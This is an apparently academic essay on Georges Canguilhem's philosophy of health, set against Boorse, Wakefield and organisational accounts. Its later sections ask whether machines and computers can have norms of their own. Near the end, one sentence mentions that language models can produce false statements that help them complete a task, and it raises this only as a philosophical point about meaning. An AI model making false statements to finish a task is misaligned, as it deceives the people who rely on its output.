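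Canguilhem had an answer to this, because he held that some norms are pathological and judged them by how much variation they allow. The mountain dweller with thickened blood can do less than before and tolerate less added strain, so his high red cell count is an inferior norm even though his own body established it. The same applies to a person dependent on a drug. He may want the next dose more than anything, but he can no longer do without it, and his life has less room for anything else.

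This moves the question from preference to range, but why should a wider range be better? If it is better because organisms with a wider range are more likely to survive when conditions change, then survival is the real standard, and many of Canguilhem's opponents would agree. He wanted a standard beyond survival, because he thought living was more than preserving oneself. If a wider range is better because living beings prefer it, as Canguilhem suggests when he says that they prefer health to disease, then the standard is preference again. A person can escape this circle by explaining what she wants the wider range for, but a fly can't, so it is hard to see what the theory adds to survival and reproduction in the case of flies.

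One of Canguilhem's own cases shows that the objection also has practical consequences. He remembered a farm labourer with an intellectual disability whose shins had been broken by a cart wheel. The man's employer, afraid of being held responsible, had not sent him for treatment, and the bones had joined at an angle. The neighbours reported it, and a hospital surgeon broke the bones again and set them properly. Canguilhem remarked that the surgeon's idea of the human leg was different from that of the labourer and his employer, though it would not have satisfied a champion runner or a ballet dancer.

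He thought the surgeon was right, and allowed physicians to overrule patients who are grossly ignorant of the minimum their bodies need. Straightened legs would let the man do more, so the operation fits Canguilhem's preference for a wider range of life. But the surgeon applied a standard that the labourer had not set. He knew what straight legs allow other people to do, and reasonably supposed that this man would be better off doing the same.

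## Can health be defined without norms that the organism sets?

The surgeon who straightened the labourer's legs judged them by what legs allow other people to do. The American philosopher Christopher Boorse thinks that all judgements of health rest on this kind of comparison, and that the comparison involves no value judgements. In his view, biologists find out what each part of the body typically does in human beings, and a person is healthy if his own parts can do it about as well or better. Whether someone has a disease is then a question for natural science, and neither the patient nor his organism has to set a norm.

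### Health as typical functioning

Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, builds his definition in four steps.

1. Choose a *reference class*, a group of organisms that work in the same way. Boorse uses members of one species who share a sex and an age group.
2. A part's *normal function* is the contribution it typically makes, in this class, to the individual's survival and reproduction.
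3. An organism is healthy if each part is ready to perform all its normal functions, on the occasions that typically call for them, with at least typical efficiency.
4. A disease is an internal state that reduces one or more of these abilities below typical efficiency.

Boorse admits that the point below the mean at which poor functioning becomes disease is a matter of convention. On his theory, unusually good functioning is never disease. He also judges a part by how well it serves survival and reproduction rather than by how active it is, so too much thyroid hormone can be as bad as too little. His theory is therefore not the crude appeal to averages that Canguilhem attacked. Boorse can easily distinguish the two men with a pulse of 45, because the runner's heart supplies his body at least as well as most hearts do and the other man's does not.

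Boorse's theory also explains some otherwise puzzling medical judgements. A person who stops making insulin has a disease for life, however well injections control it, while a person who recovers from scurvy by eating fruit no longer has a disease. Both depend on a substance from outside the body, but Boorse thinks the cases differ because making insulin is typical of our species and making vitamin C is not.

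Boorse denies that "disease" means something bad or something to treat. Being short may spoil a person's life more than a mild allergy does, but only the allergy is a disease. Cowpox is a disease even though catching it could save someone's life in a smallpox epidemic. Physicians prescribe contraceptives without thinking that fertility is a disease. He calls the absence of disease *theoretical health* and distinguishes it from *practical health*, which is roughly the absence of anything that needs treatment. He could accept much of what Canguilhem says about why people go to physicians and reply that it concerns only practical health.

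In *What is it to be healthy?*, Kingma (2007) argues that Boorse cannot keep values out of his account of health, and she mainly criticizes his use of reference classes. A short-sighted woman sees badly compared with other women but typically compared with other short-sighted people, and we cannot determine by observation which comparison is correct. In *Pregnancy Is a Survival Pathology*, Zhou (2025) replies on Boorse's behalf that we cannot test whether a condition is typical by comparing someone who has it only with others who have it. This answers the short-sight example, but the comparisons physicians make in practice are less clear-cut. When they assess a child's bone density, they may adjust for puberty, body size and muscle mass as well as age and sex, and they choose these adjustments partly because they already know which children are healthy.

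*Health and Reference Classes* (2020) defends theories like Boorse's by arguing that such objections demand too much of scientific method, and that the line between health and pathology need not depend on personal or cultural values. This defence is fair up to a point, because a choice guided by biology is not in itself a value judgement. But ageing and pregnancy make it doubtful that biology can always settle the choice.

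### Adding harm or self-maintenance

Jerome Wakefield, an American scholar of mental health, proposed in 1992 that a disorder is a *harmful dysfunction*. Some internal mechanism must fail to perform its natural function, and the failure must harm the person by the standards of his or her culture. A mechanism's natural function is the effect that explains why natural selection produced and kept it. If one of a woman's kidneys stops working but the other does all she needs, the failure doesn't harm her, so on Wakefield's view she has no disorder.

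Hausman (2014) describes Boorse's theory as embedded, with some differences, in Wakefield's. One difference is that Wakefield looks to a mechanism's evolutionary past, while Boorse looks at what it contributes now. They differ more sharply over whether a condition must be harmful to count as a disease. In his reply to Wakefield, Boorse (2024) quotes his own earlier claims that the distinction between normal and pathological is medicine's basic theoretical concept and that every human being has some pathology at some level. By his definition, then, everyone is diseased. This matters little if "disease" only records a departure from typical functioning, but it makes the word much less useful to a patient who wants to know whether she is well.

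Cristian Saborido, Alvaro Moreno and colleagues developed an *organisational* account, in which a part's function is its contribution to the organism's self-maintenance. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping keeps the body alive, and the body in turn nourishes and repairs the heart. A part malfunctions when it cannot do what the organism's own regulation requires. If a woman runs upstairs and her heart doesn't respond to the nerves and hormones that should speed it up, it is malfunctioning by a standard internal to her body, regardless of how other people's hearts behave.

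This view is the closest of the three to Canguilhem's, and Veit (2023), in *Two Kinds of Biological Normativity*, notes that its proponents sometimes draw the connection themselves. Veit classes their norms and Canguilhem's as *subjective* because they come from an organism acting in its surroundings. An organism need not feel anything to have such norms. *Objective* biological norms come from what natural selection favoured, as in Wakefield's idea of function, or from what a part contributes to survival and reproduction, as in Boorse's theory.

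John Matthewson and Paul Griffiths, whom Veit discusses, defend objective norms with four examples of biological failure. Mice with faulty receptors for leptin, a hormone that controls hunger, become obese. Glow-worms whose bodies work normally cannot find mates because artificial light confuses them. A monkey flower in poor soil flowers early and makes fewer seeds. A person who grew up in a cold climate has fewer sweat glands and so suffers after moving to a hot one.

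Three of these four failures depend on the surroundings as well as the body, and the last closely resembles the case of the nursemaid who became unwell in the mountains. Canguilhem was right that we often have to look at the relation between organism and milieu, but the examples show that we can do this without supposing that the organism sets the norm.

Veit thinks we need both kinds of norm and cannot reduce either to the other. That seems right for biology, where people ask many different questions. But a physician with one patient still has to know what to do when the two conflict.

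### Five hard cases

Boorse discusses all five of the cases below or close equivalents. Most of the other entries are what follows from each definition.

| Case | Boorse | Wakefield | Saborido and Moreno | Canguilhem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected early tumour | Disease | Disorder if risk counts as harm | Unclear until it disturbs the body's upkeep | Disease only in the light of what it did to others |
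| Signer who was born deaf | Disease, which need not be bad | Depends on whose culture judges | Unclear | Anomaly, whose importance depends on the milieu |
| Ordinary ageing | Mostly healthy for one's age | Probably no disorder | Declining health | Declining health |
| Pregnancy | Healthy | Healthy | Healthy if the system spans generations | Healthy, with a narrower margin for a time |
| Content in a sheltered life after brain injury | Disease | Disorder if a narrow life counts as harm | Unclear, since others do part of the upkeep | Less healthy |

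Suppose a man has a pea-sized pancreatic tumour and feels well. Boorse calls this a disease because the tissue in that part of the pancreas has stopped functioning, even if the man still digests his food normally. Boorse concedes that some tumours may disturb no normal function, and he cannot explain these exceptions.

Soto and Sonnenschein (2023), in *Georges Canguilhem, the Health-Disease Transition and the Return of Organicism*, take Canguilhem's view to imply that someone with a silent cancer is not unhealthy, because he is not experiencing illness. They say the same of a person who tests positive for the coronavirus but has no symptoms. This follows from Canguilhem's refusal to locate disease in cells, but it is a poor description of a man whose best hope is an operation he does not yet know he needs. Defining health as a margin of tolerance does not help, since a small tumour may not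 yet have reduced what he can tolerate. Canguilhem has to say that the tumour is pathological because of what it will probably do, judging from earlier patients, and he then agrees with Boorse, who reaches that conclusion more directly.

Canguilhem's account handles tumours that will never cause harm better than Boorse's does. Between 1993 and 2011, as clinics in South Korea offered ultrasound scans of the neck, diagnoses of thyroid cancer rose about fifteenfold, while deaths from it hardly changed. Most of these patients had surgery, and many then needed hormone tablets for life. Boorse could reply that he never said every disease needs treatment, but then his definition does not help the surgeon, who has to ask what this tumour is likely to do to this patient.

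A woman born deaf grew up with sign language, works, has friends and does not want to hear. On Boorse's theory she has a disease, because ears typically help people survive and reproduce and hers do not. He would add that this does not settle whether she is badly off. His position is consistent, but it leaves out everything she and her physician might disagree about. On Wakefield's theory, whether she has a disorder depends partly on whether deafness harms her by the standards of her culture, but she belongs to both a deaf community and a mostly hearing country, whose standards may differ.

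If we compare a woman born deaf only with herself, as Goldstein recommended, we find no loss, because she has never been able to hear. Organisational theorists have a similar difficulty, since her body has always maintained itself without hearing.

Canguilhem can at least explain the difference by the relation between a person's body and surroundings. In the nineteenth century, about one person in 25 was born deaf in Chilmark, a town on the island of Martha's Vineyard in Massachusetts, and hearing neighbours commonly signed. A deaf islander could trade, gossip and marry there much like anyone else. In Boston he would have been just as deaf, but would have met few people he could talk to. Canguilhem had this relation in mind when he said that short sight is normal in a farming society and abnormal in the navy.

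His rule for ranking norms is less helpful. A hearing person who signs can do whatever the deaf woman can do and can also hear a car coming from behind, so by his rule her norm is inferior. But few hearing people sign as she does, and when her life is compared with theirs, each includes something the other lacks. The rule then ranks neither above the other, and it doesn't settle whether parents should choose an implant for a deaf baby.

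Kidneys filter on average about 107 millilitres of fluid a minute in people in their thirties, and about 75 in people over seventy. Boorse compares people within age groups, so he would count a 75-year-old woman whose kidneys filter 75 millilitres a minute as healthy in this respect, though that rate would be low for a woman in her thirties. Kidney specialists, however, use the same cut-off for all adults and diagnose chronic disease below 60.

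Boorse saw in 1977 that hardened arteries and enlarged prostates are typical of old men, yet medicine treats them as diseases. He suggested counting any limitation caused by environmental agents as a disease, however common. This covers lungs irritated by polluted air, but not changes that come from within the body. Much later he considered treating normal ageing itself as pathological, which would mean comparing old people with younger ones. He cannot use statistics to decide whether to compare them with younger people or with others their own age.

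Wakefield would probably find no disorder in ordinary ageing, however much it harms us. Natural selection acts only weakly on what happens after people have raised their children, so a worn heart at ninety may not be failing at anything it evolved to do.

Canguilhem can assess an old person's health without comparing her with others of her age. An old woman may do everything she wants on an ordinary day and still be less able to cope with a bad one. The heatwave of August 2003 killed about 15,000 people in France, most of them over 75. Rattan (2013), writing about the biology of ageing, calls an organism's capacity to buffer disturbances its *homeodynamic space*, and regards it as what ultimately determines an individual's health. This is Canguilhem's margin in physiological terms, and it explains the heatwave deaths better than a comparison with other old people does. But because the margin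 shrinks gradually, we can't use it to identify a point at which ageing becomes disease.

Boorse thinks it would be "game over" for a theory of medicine if it implied that pregnancy is pathological. In 2024 Anna Smajdor and Joona Räsänen argued that some theories, though not Boorse's, give good reasons to count pregnancy as a disease. Zhou argues that Boorse's theory also implies that it is a disease.

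Zhou first observes that pregnancy commonly involves insomnia (in about 80 per cent of women), heartburn, bleeding gums and, at birth, torn tissue (in up to 85 per cent). A woman with these problems is typical among pregnant women but functions badly compared with other women of her age. We should compare a runner's pulse with other runners' because running is a typical human activity, but we should not compare a feverish patient only with others who have the same infection. Whether we should compare a pregnant woman only with other pregnant women therefore depends on whether pregnancy is a typical occasion. Zhou says it is not, because few women are pregnant at any one time.

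Boorse compared pregnancy with sleep, in which one function normally inhibits others. Zhou replies that reduced consciousness usually improves sleep, while insomnia during pregnancy doesn't help the fetus grow. Zhou adds that producing a baby can't offset the harm, because Boorse names both survival and reproduction as goals and doesn't rank them in his definition. Zhou concludes that pregnancy is a "survival pathology".

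The step about typical occasions is weak. Few women are pregnant at any one time, but in most countries the large majority will be at some point, and Boorse could reasonably count over lifetimes. Zhou does show that Boorse must choose how to count and how to rank two goals, and that Boorse's four steps settle neither choice.

Pregnancy is simplest to explain on Wakefield's account. In an ordinary pregnancy the womb and placenta do what selection shaped them to do, while in pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure, something goes wrong. Pregnancy is harder to explain on the organisational account, because it does little to maintain the mother. Saborido and colleagues answered in 2011 that the self-maintaining system can include both parent and offspring.

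Pregnancy seems a good example of norm-setting in Canguilhem's sense. A pregnant woman's blood volume rises by nearly half, and her heart pumps about a third more blood. Her body settles into these new values for some months, then largely returns to the old ones. She also has less in reserve, so influenza is more dangerous to her than to other women of her age. Canguilhem could still call her healthy, because he thought that part of the point of health is being able to take risks with it, and pregnancy is one way of using that ability.

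Canguilhem has no good answer to whether an unwanted pregnancy is pathological. He traces norms both to the body's activity and to what the living person finds bad. In an unwanted pregnancy, the body sustains a state that the woman rejects, and he does not say whether the body or the woman sets the norm. Rachel Cooper, a philosopher of medicine whom Zhou discusses, holds that an unwanted pregnancy may be pathological and a wanted one is not.

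Boorse says that a haemophiliac whom others protect from every injury still has a disease, because health is readiness to function and not only functioning today. So he need not call Goldstein's contented patients healthy just because they managed well in the situations they met. Canguilhem would agree that protection doesn't make the haemophiliac healthy.

Boorse and Canguilhem differ over what a healthy person must be ready for. Boorse requires readiness only for situations typical of the species. He tells the story that Lucrezia Borgia built up a tolerance to arsenic so that she could share the poisoned dishes she served her guests. For Boorse, the tolerance was not itself a gain in health, although it protected her from the poison. Canguilhem would have to count it as a gain, unless it weakened her in other ways, because she could now survive something that would have killed her before.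 *Saúde é colocar-se em risco* (2017), whose title means "health is putting oneself at risk", emphasises this side of his thought.

Veit borrows another example of a sheltered life from the philosopher Heather Browning, who once looked after a captive lemur. The lemur had lost an arm in an accident and got about happily on three limbs. Matthewson and Griffiths would say that something had gone wrong with it. Veit thinks Goldstein and Canguilhem would not call its condition pathological, because it could still pursue its goals.

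This is too generous, at least as a reading of Canguilhem. He thought the young man with the saw injury was less healthy than before, however pleased the man was. The lemur had keepers to feed it and no predators to escape, so we can infer little about its margin of tolerance from its ease. A hermit who chooses to stay in his cell is different, because he may be quite able to leave.

### The ability to adapt

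The World Health Organization defined health in 1948 as "a state of complete physical, mental and social well-being". Critics have long complained that this makes nearly everyone unhealthy nearly all the time. A 2009 *Lancet* editorial proposed defining health instead as "the ability to adapt". In *Pinpointing health*, a column in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, Van Der Weyden (2009) reported that this idea came from Canguilhem, but suspected that the debate was superfluous because ordinary people know that health means a state of wellbeing.

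Thirty-eight experts met in the Netherlands for two days to discuss a replacement. Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, took part and reported that the participants decided they could not produce a new definition, as quoted on the web page *trying to make sense of health*. *How should we define health?* (Huber, Knottnerus and colleagues, 2011) nevertheless offered a formula, "the ability to adapt and to self manage". Many participants preferred to call it a concept, because a definition would have to set exact boundaries. The article cites the *Lancet* editorial but does not mention Canguilhem.

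Huber and colleagues had practical reasons for objecting to a definition of health as complete wellbeing. Nobody can measure complete wellbeing, and requiring it encourages physicians and drug companies to lower the thresholds for treatment. The requirement also classifies everyone with a chronic disease as ill, although many live with one for decades. On their account, a healthy body restores its balance after stress, at a new level if necessary. A mentally healthy person can make sense of a difficult situation and cope with it, and a socially healthy one can meet obligations and take part in work and other activities despite an illness.

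"Adapt" is a poor translation of what Canguilhem meant, because a person can adapt well to a single narrow milieu. The physician John Ryle wrote that a small, stocky Durham miner, whose build might owe something to childhood malnutrition, was probably better adapted to life underground than a robust police recruit. Boorse answered that this would be a bad principle for labour law, since some of the miner's adaptations might be signs of disease. Canguilhem could agree with Boorse, because he would ask how the miner would cope if the pit closed.

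In *Health, Vital Goals, and Central Human Capabilities*, Venkatapuram (2012) avoids the problem in another way. He defines health as the ability to engage in a set of basic human activities, which he chooses by ethical reasoning about what a life of equal dignity requires. A malnourished miner who has come to terms with his body could still have a claim to something better. Because the standard comes from neither statistics nor the miner, it is suitable for public policy, but it cannot define health for non-human animals such as lemurs.

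### Who has to do the managing?

If health is the ability to manage oneself, a sick person who copes badly may seem to have failed, and a government that wants to cut services may find this convenient. Huber and colleagues did not intend that. They wanted to give patients more control, and they counted social conditions among the things that affect health. But they cited a self-management course from Stanford as evidence that people with chronic illnesses can feel healthy despite their limitations, and added that the costs of care also fell. The English health service tested a version of the course in a randomised trial of 629 patients, published in 2007. The patients gained confidence and energy but did not use routine services significantly less.

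One of the article's examples is less convincing now than when it was published. Huber and colleagues cited patients with chronic fatigue syndrome who reported improvement after cognitive behavioural therapy. Many patients objected to such treatment because it seemed to blame their illness on how they thought about it. In 2021, England's clinical guideline body advised physicians to offer the therapy only to help patients live with the illness, not to cure it.

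Canguilhem's theory gives less support to blaming the patient than the slogan does. The woman he describes at a hospital consultation could not take care of herself because she had a household to look after. On his view, her trouble lay in the relation between her body and her milieu, so having a neighbour fetch the bread might have helped her as much as being taught to cope.

### Measuring adaptability

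Huber and colleagues suggested starting with existing questionnaires, such as illustrated charts on which patients rate six aspects of their daily functioning from 1 to 5. They admitted that few instruments measure a person's capacity to cope or the body's resilience. In a larger study published in 2016, Huber and others used interviews and group discussions with 140 people and a survey of 1,938 to identify six dimensions of health, from bodily functions to meaning in life. Patients thought all six were about equally important, while physicians took a narrower view.

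These ratings record how people are doing now. A man with a fixed routine and a devoted wife might give himself high scores on every dimension, yet be helpless a week after her death. To measure his adaptability, we would have to see how he responds to change.

Physicians already test how well single functions cope with a challenge. In a glucose tolerance test, the patient drinks 75 grams of glucose, and a laboratory measures the level in the blood two hours later. The test finds diabetes in some people whose fasting level is below the cut-off for the disease. An exercise test can reveal a heart problem that does not show at rest. Such tests measure something close to Canguilhem's margin of tolerance, but physicians still read the results against cut-offs drawn from other people. No comparable test exists for a whole life, because it would be unethical to take away a man's wife or home to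 see how well he adapts.

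## Why did Canguilhem think that machines have no norms of their own?

Mechanics, like physicians, test things under strain and compare the results with a cut-off. A car that takes too long to stop, for example, fails its inspection. Canguilhem thought that this standard belongs to carmakers, drivers and pedestrians, and that the car has no standard of its own. He defended this view in three texts over more than thirty years, during which machines changed a great deal. Some of his arguments depend on what machines could do when he was writing, while others would apply to anything people might build.

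### A machine's purpose comes from its maker

The earliest text began as a lecture in 1946–47 and became a chapter of *Knowledge of Life*. In its English translation, *Machine and Organism* (Canguilhem, 1992), Canguilhem complains that philosophers had nearly always used machines to explain organisms and hardly ever the reverse. In 1696, for example, the Italian physician Baglivi described the jaws as pincers, the heart as a pump and the lungs as a pair of bellows. But a mechanism only passes on movement, so a machine needs a source of energy. As long as a person or an ox had to turn the crank, explaining bodies by machines was circular. The comparison became tempting once people had clocks and water mills that seemed to run by themselves.

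René Descartes made the most influential use of the comparison between bodies and machines. He imagined a machine of earth that God had built to resemble a human body as closely as possible. Canguilhem points out that such a machine requires a builder with a purpose and a living body to copy. Descartes has therefore moved purpose from the body's operation to its construction without eliminating it. We can explain how a watch runs by describing only its springs and wheels, but to explain why anyone put them together, we have to mention people who wanted to know the time.

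This criticism doesn't refute every mechanical explanation of life. In *The Return of Vitalism*, a study of Canguilhem, Wolfe reports a reply by the historian Stephen Gaukroger, who reads Descartes as holding that we should explain bodies in the way we explain machines. That view doesn't commit Descartes to saying that bodies are machines or that nothing in them is directed at a goal. A mechanist today also doesn't need a divine builder, because natural selection explains how bodies came to have their parts. Canguilhem accepted natural selection. It even supports the contrast he wants to draw between machines and organisms, since on Darwin's account organisms, unlike machines, came to exist without anyone wanting them.

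Canguilhem then contrasted organisms, which build, maintain, regulate and repair themselves, with machines, which depend on a mechanic to build them and a machinist to look after them. A moment's carelessness can ruin a machine. He knew that some machines regulate themselves, but said that people had simply grafted one machine onto another. In his view, servomechanisms and electronic automata shift the question of how machines depend on us but do not fundamentally change it.

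A thermostat shows what he means. It keeps a room at 20 degrees, but somebody chose 20. We could add a device that sets the temperature according to the price of electricity, but then somebody chose the goal of saving money. However many devices we add, the last one still serves a purpose that a person chose.

The trouble with this reply is that we could give it about any machine, however independent it became, and we could say something similar about some animals. Modern dairy cows have such large udders because farmers have bred them for milk over many generations. If a cow's udder becomes infected, she is still ill, whatever the farmer plans to do with her. So a being can owe its form to people's purposes and still have norms of its own.

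Canguilhem could answer that a breeder only chooses which animals mate, and that each calf then builds itself. This is a good answer, but it makes self-construction the important difference. Having served somebody's purpose from the start is then not enough to rule out a thing's having norms of its own. His wording is compatible with this, since he says that we may regard living organisation as the condition of machines "as long as a machine cannot construct itself".

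### Organs with more than one use

Canguilhem thought that machines are more purposive than organisms, although people who contrast the two often say the reverse. The more exactly an engineer specifies the result, the less the machine can do besides produce it. Its parts are standardised, so a mechanic can swap one spark plug for another of the same type, but no spark plug can do the work of a fuel pump.

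In an organism, one part can often do another's work, and a part may do work that nobody suspected. Brain damage that would leave an adult without speech often has no such effect on a young child, because other areas of the brain come to support language. When surgeons removed the stomachs of patients with ulcers, the patients had less trouble with digestion than with making blood. Physiologists have since found that the stomach produces a protein we need to absorb vitamin B12, without which the body can't make enough red blood cells.

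Canguilhem's most surprising example is an experiment by the biologist Robert Courrier on a pregnant rabbit. Courrier moved one placenta from the womb to the abdominal cavity, where it attached to the intestine. He also removed the ovaries, which normally help to sustain a pregnancy. The placentas still in the womb aborted, while the one on the intestine went to term. Canguilhem remarks that the intestine had behaved like a uterus, and perhaps more successfully. He makes rather too much of this, because the placenta may have contributed more than the intestine did, and in women a pregnancy outside the womb is usually dangerous. Still, no machine of the 1940s could have adapted even to this extent.

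Canguilhem found stronger evidence in embryos. The German biologist Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo, and each grew into a complete larva. When experimenters joined two eggs, they got a single large larva. Cutting a half-built watch in two does not produce two watches. Canguilhem concluded that Descartes was wrong to suppose that an egg contains a separate ready-made mechanism for each organ.

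Canguilhem thought this latitude also explained why there are malformed animals but no monstrous machines. A calf with a fifth leg has to find some way of walking, and it may succeed. He wrote that life is "improvisation, acting as circumstances permit". If a factory fits a car door upside down, the only thing wrong is that the car doesn't match the drawings or suit its driver.

This comparison is more closely tied to the machines of his day than any of his others. In 1936, Alan Turing had already described a single machine that could carry out any computation if someone gave it the right instructions. Engineers were soon building general-purpose computers, and they later built networks that reroute messages when a cable breaks. Such a network has considerable latitude, but its users still supply the messages and the reasons for sending them. A parasite that can live in only one species of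 host has very little latitude, yet Canguilhem would not deny that it has norms. He used latitude to judge how good an organism's norms are, but we can't use it to determine whether a thing has norms at all.

### Tools as part of human life

Canguilhem went on to describe machines as organs of the human species, an idea he took partly from the nineteenth-century German writer Ernst Kapp. Fiant explains in *Canguilhem and the Machine Metaphor in Life Sciences* that Kapp thought people unconsciously project the forms and movements of their bodies into their tools, so that a hammer reproduces what the arm and fist do together. Canguilhem found this convincing for hammers and levers, but not for fire or the wheel, which don't extend any part of the body. He also liked the anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan's comparison of tool use to an amoeba pushing out part of itself to seize its prey.

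If tools continue what living bodies do, people should be able to invent them before they have a science of how they work. The steam engine fits this prediction. It developed from pumps that drained mines, and James Watt perfected his double-acting engine in 1784, forty years before Sadi Carnot published a theory of the power of heat.

Canguilhem found further support in factories. Frederick Taylor and his followers measured workers' movements in order to eliminate the unnecessary ones, as if the worker were another machine. They then discovered that the worker's body needed some movements that contributed nothing to the product. Industrial designers began to adapt machines to workers instead. Whether a machine is well or badly designed thus depends on how well it suits a living being's work.

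This explains where the norms of tools come from, but it doesn't show that a machine descended from tools could never have norms of its own. Living things presumably arose from chemical processes that had no norms, and we don't conclude from this that an amoeba has none.

### Why a society is more like a tool

In *The Problem of Regulation in the Organism and in Society*, a lecture from the mid-1950s, Canguilhem (2012) asked whether a society is a kind of organism. He started from a difference between illness and social trouble. Physicians may disagree about what is wrong with a patient's liver, but they all want it to secrete bile. People of good will agree that child labour and arbitrary policing are bad, but they disagree about what a good society would be like, and one person's remedy may seem to another worse than the original problem.

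Canguilhem concluded that an organism's norm is given with its existence, whereas the members of a society have to look for theirs. Taken literally, this would make illness impossible, because a sick organism also exists. He must mean, as in his thesis, that an organism favours some states over others before anyone asks what it ought to be like.

Walter Cannon, the physiologist known for his work on homeostasis, had suggested that societies regulate themselves much as bodies do, as when a period of conservatism provokes a revolt and the revolt leads back to conservatism. Canguilhem replied that this alternation happens only under parliamentary government, which people invented to channel discontent. Societies have no inherent regulation, so their members have to add it, and it always remains precarious. In this respect, he said, a society is more like a machine or a tool than an organism.

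The lecture improves on the earlier essay because it separates being well regulated from having a norm of one's own. Canguilhem thought that a society has to get its purpose from outside itself, even though it consists of living people, has parts that work together and may stay stable for centuries. A machine with excellent feedback could therefore also have to get its purpose from outside, whatever its materials and whenever engineers built it.

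However, he exaggerates how much people agree about health. He says that the ideal for a sick organism is a healthy organism of the same species, which is hard to reconcile with his usual view that health is measured against the individual. The farm labourer's employer, for example, was content with the legs that the surgeon wanted to straighten. Canguilhem was modest about the lecture's success and told his audience that there is no proof in these matters.

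### Computers and thinking

By 1980 the machines that interested people most were computers. In *The Brain and Thought*, a lecture at the Sorbonne, Canguilhem (1980) called "artificial intelligence" an abuse of language. His worries were partly political. He mentioned IBM and Leonid Plyushch, a dissident whom the Soviet authorities had confined in a psychiatric hospital, as two signs that powerful people were interested in making others think normally. He accepted that scientists could use the computer as a model of the brain, but he objected that advertisers had taken over the comparison. They could make people less likely to object to buying a computer by suggesting that everyone already had one in his head. The comparison also allowed decision-makers to hide behind an anonymous machine. These worries were reasonable, but they don't show that the comparison is false.

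Canguilhem's philosophical case starts from Blaise Pascal, who invented a calculating machine in the seventeenth century. Pascal wrote that what the machine did came nearer to thought than anything animals do, but that nothing it did would make us attribute a will to it, as we do to animals. Canguilhem also notes that Pascal tried fifty versions before he was satisfied. When Canguilhem wrote that "there is no computer at the absolute origin of the computer," he meant that the determination to build a machine that could calculate was Pascal's, not the machine's.

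Canguilhem also denied that computers could invent. He thought a computer could work out a rocket's path but could not formulate the law of gravitation. His example of invention was a discovery by the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who had been stuck for some time on a problem about what he called Fuchsian functions. As Poincaré stepped onto a bus, he suddenly realised that the transformations he had used to define these functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. Canguilhem thought a machine might give a solution to a problem if people had supplied all the data, but he could not imagine it making a discovery like Poincaré's.

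This argument looks weaker now than when Canguilhem made it. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s, and AI systems have since gone much further. A defender can point out that people still chose the problems, but then the argument is that machines have no reason to care about a problem, which is Pascal's point about will. Canguilhem's ally here, the mathematician René Thom, had said only that the brain would remain irreplaceable for a long time.

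Canguilhem's last argument is about meaning, and does not depend on how much computers can do. He says that a computer produces relations *between* pieces of data, but meaning is a relation *to* something. A program that adds 40 and 2 does the same thing whether a shopkeeper is counting sales or a hospital clerk is counting deaths. Canguilhem adds in a note that a machine cannot play tricks, because only someone who means something can misrepresent it. Language models can now produce false statements that help them complete a task, but these examples don't settle the argument, because whether the models are lying depends on whether they mean anything.

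If he is right, no increase in speed or memory will turn a calculator into a thinker. But a brain cell also only responds to signals from other cells, and no single cell contains a thought about deaths. Canguilhem agrees, and says that the person, present in a world of things and other people, does the thinking. A defender of machines can likewise say that we should consider the whole system and what it does in the world, not the processor. The argument therefore counts against chips and brains considered by themselves. To rule out thought in the whole system, he would have to explain what puts a person in relation to the world and show that nothing people build could have it.

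### Vitalism without a vital force

Canguilhem's critics may suspect that he assumed from the start that only living things can have norms, because he called norm-setting *vital* normativity and described himself as a vitalist. Vitalism is usually the view that living things contain or obey something beyond physics and chemistry. Driesch, for example, could find no physical structure that would explain how half a sea urchin embryo became a whole larva, so he inferred a non-physical organising force and called it an *entelechy*.

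Wolfe describes two occasions when people thought they had refuted vitalism. In 1828 Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a substance found in urine, from inorganic compounds, which suggested that living bodies have no special chemistry. A century later, philosophers of the Vienna Circle argued against Driesch that physical events have only physical causes, so an entelechy could not affect them.

Neither refutation affects Canguilhem much, because he did not believe in entelechies. He compared Driesch, who gave up experiments for philosophy, to a man living on an income that kept losing value. In "Aspects of Vitalism", another of his lectures from 1946–47, he treats vitalism as a demand we feel when we study living things, roughly that we should not lose sight of the living being while explaining its parts, rather than as a theory that an experiment could refute. Wöhler's work therefore doesn't refute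 his vitalism, but this kind of vitalism also gives less support to the claim that machines have no norms, because an attitude we ought to take towards organisms is not evidence about what engineers can build.

Canguilhem also denied that life is an exception to physical law. Wolfe, in *Was Canguilhem a biochauvinist?*, notes that he followed Spinoza in rejecting the view that living beings form an "empire within an empire". If the laws of physics hold in a fox as they do in a watch, the difference between them must lie in how the fox's parts are organised and what they do together. Driesch could have said that a machine organised in the same way would still lack an entelechy, but Canguilhem had given up that answer, so he had no reason to think such a machine would lack norms.

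Canguilhem assumes his conclusion at one point. He writes that a machine is something people make, for people, to produce particular effects. If we define machines this way, their purposes are ours. But we can't learn from this definition whether someone could build a thing with purposes of its own, only that we couldn't call it a machine.

### Kant's watch and Wolfe's question

Canguilhem took part of his contrast between machines and organisms from Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgment* (1790). Kant observed that the parts of a watch exist for the sake of one another but don't produce one another, so a watch can't replace a missing wheel or make more watches. A tree, however, grows its own leaves, and the leaves keep the tree alive. Kant thought we could not understand such a thing by mechanical laws alone, and wrote that no Newton would ever explain even a blade of grass that way.

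But Kant thought that the idea of purpose guides our judgement when we study organisms, without entitling us to say that they really have purposes in themselves. For example, asking what the valves in the veins were for helped William Harvey discover the circulation of the blood. The question was useful whether or not anything had intended the valves to be there.

If Canguilhem agreed with Kant about this, "organisms have norms and machines do not" is a remark about how we have to think. We don't need to look for a watch's own purposes, because we can ask the watchmaker. But if engineers could not explain what their own machine was doing, asking about the machine's purposes might help us as much as asking about an organism's, and Kant's principle would give us no reason not to.

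Wolfe asks whether Canguilhem was a *biochauvinist*, a term he takes from the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo for someone who thinks that living things are inherently special. He finds that Canguilhem moves between a cautious position, that organisms are special because of how we come to know them, and a bolder one, that they are special because of features they would have even if nobody studied them. Canguilhem takes the bolder position in the lecture on regulation, where he calls the organism an exceptional mode of being.

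Canguilhem also complicates the distinction by suggesting that living beings by their nature interpret their surroundings and need to see other living things as alive. If so, the way we know organisms is itself a fact about organisms like us. Wolfe considers calling this a "naturalised vitalism", but thinks the label fits badly with passages in which Canguilhem treats a patient's experience as something science can't replace. Wolfe ends by placing Canguilhem apart from both biochauvinists and old-fashioned vitalists, in a position Canguilhem never named.

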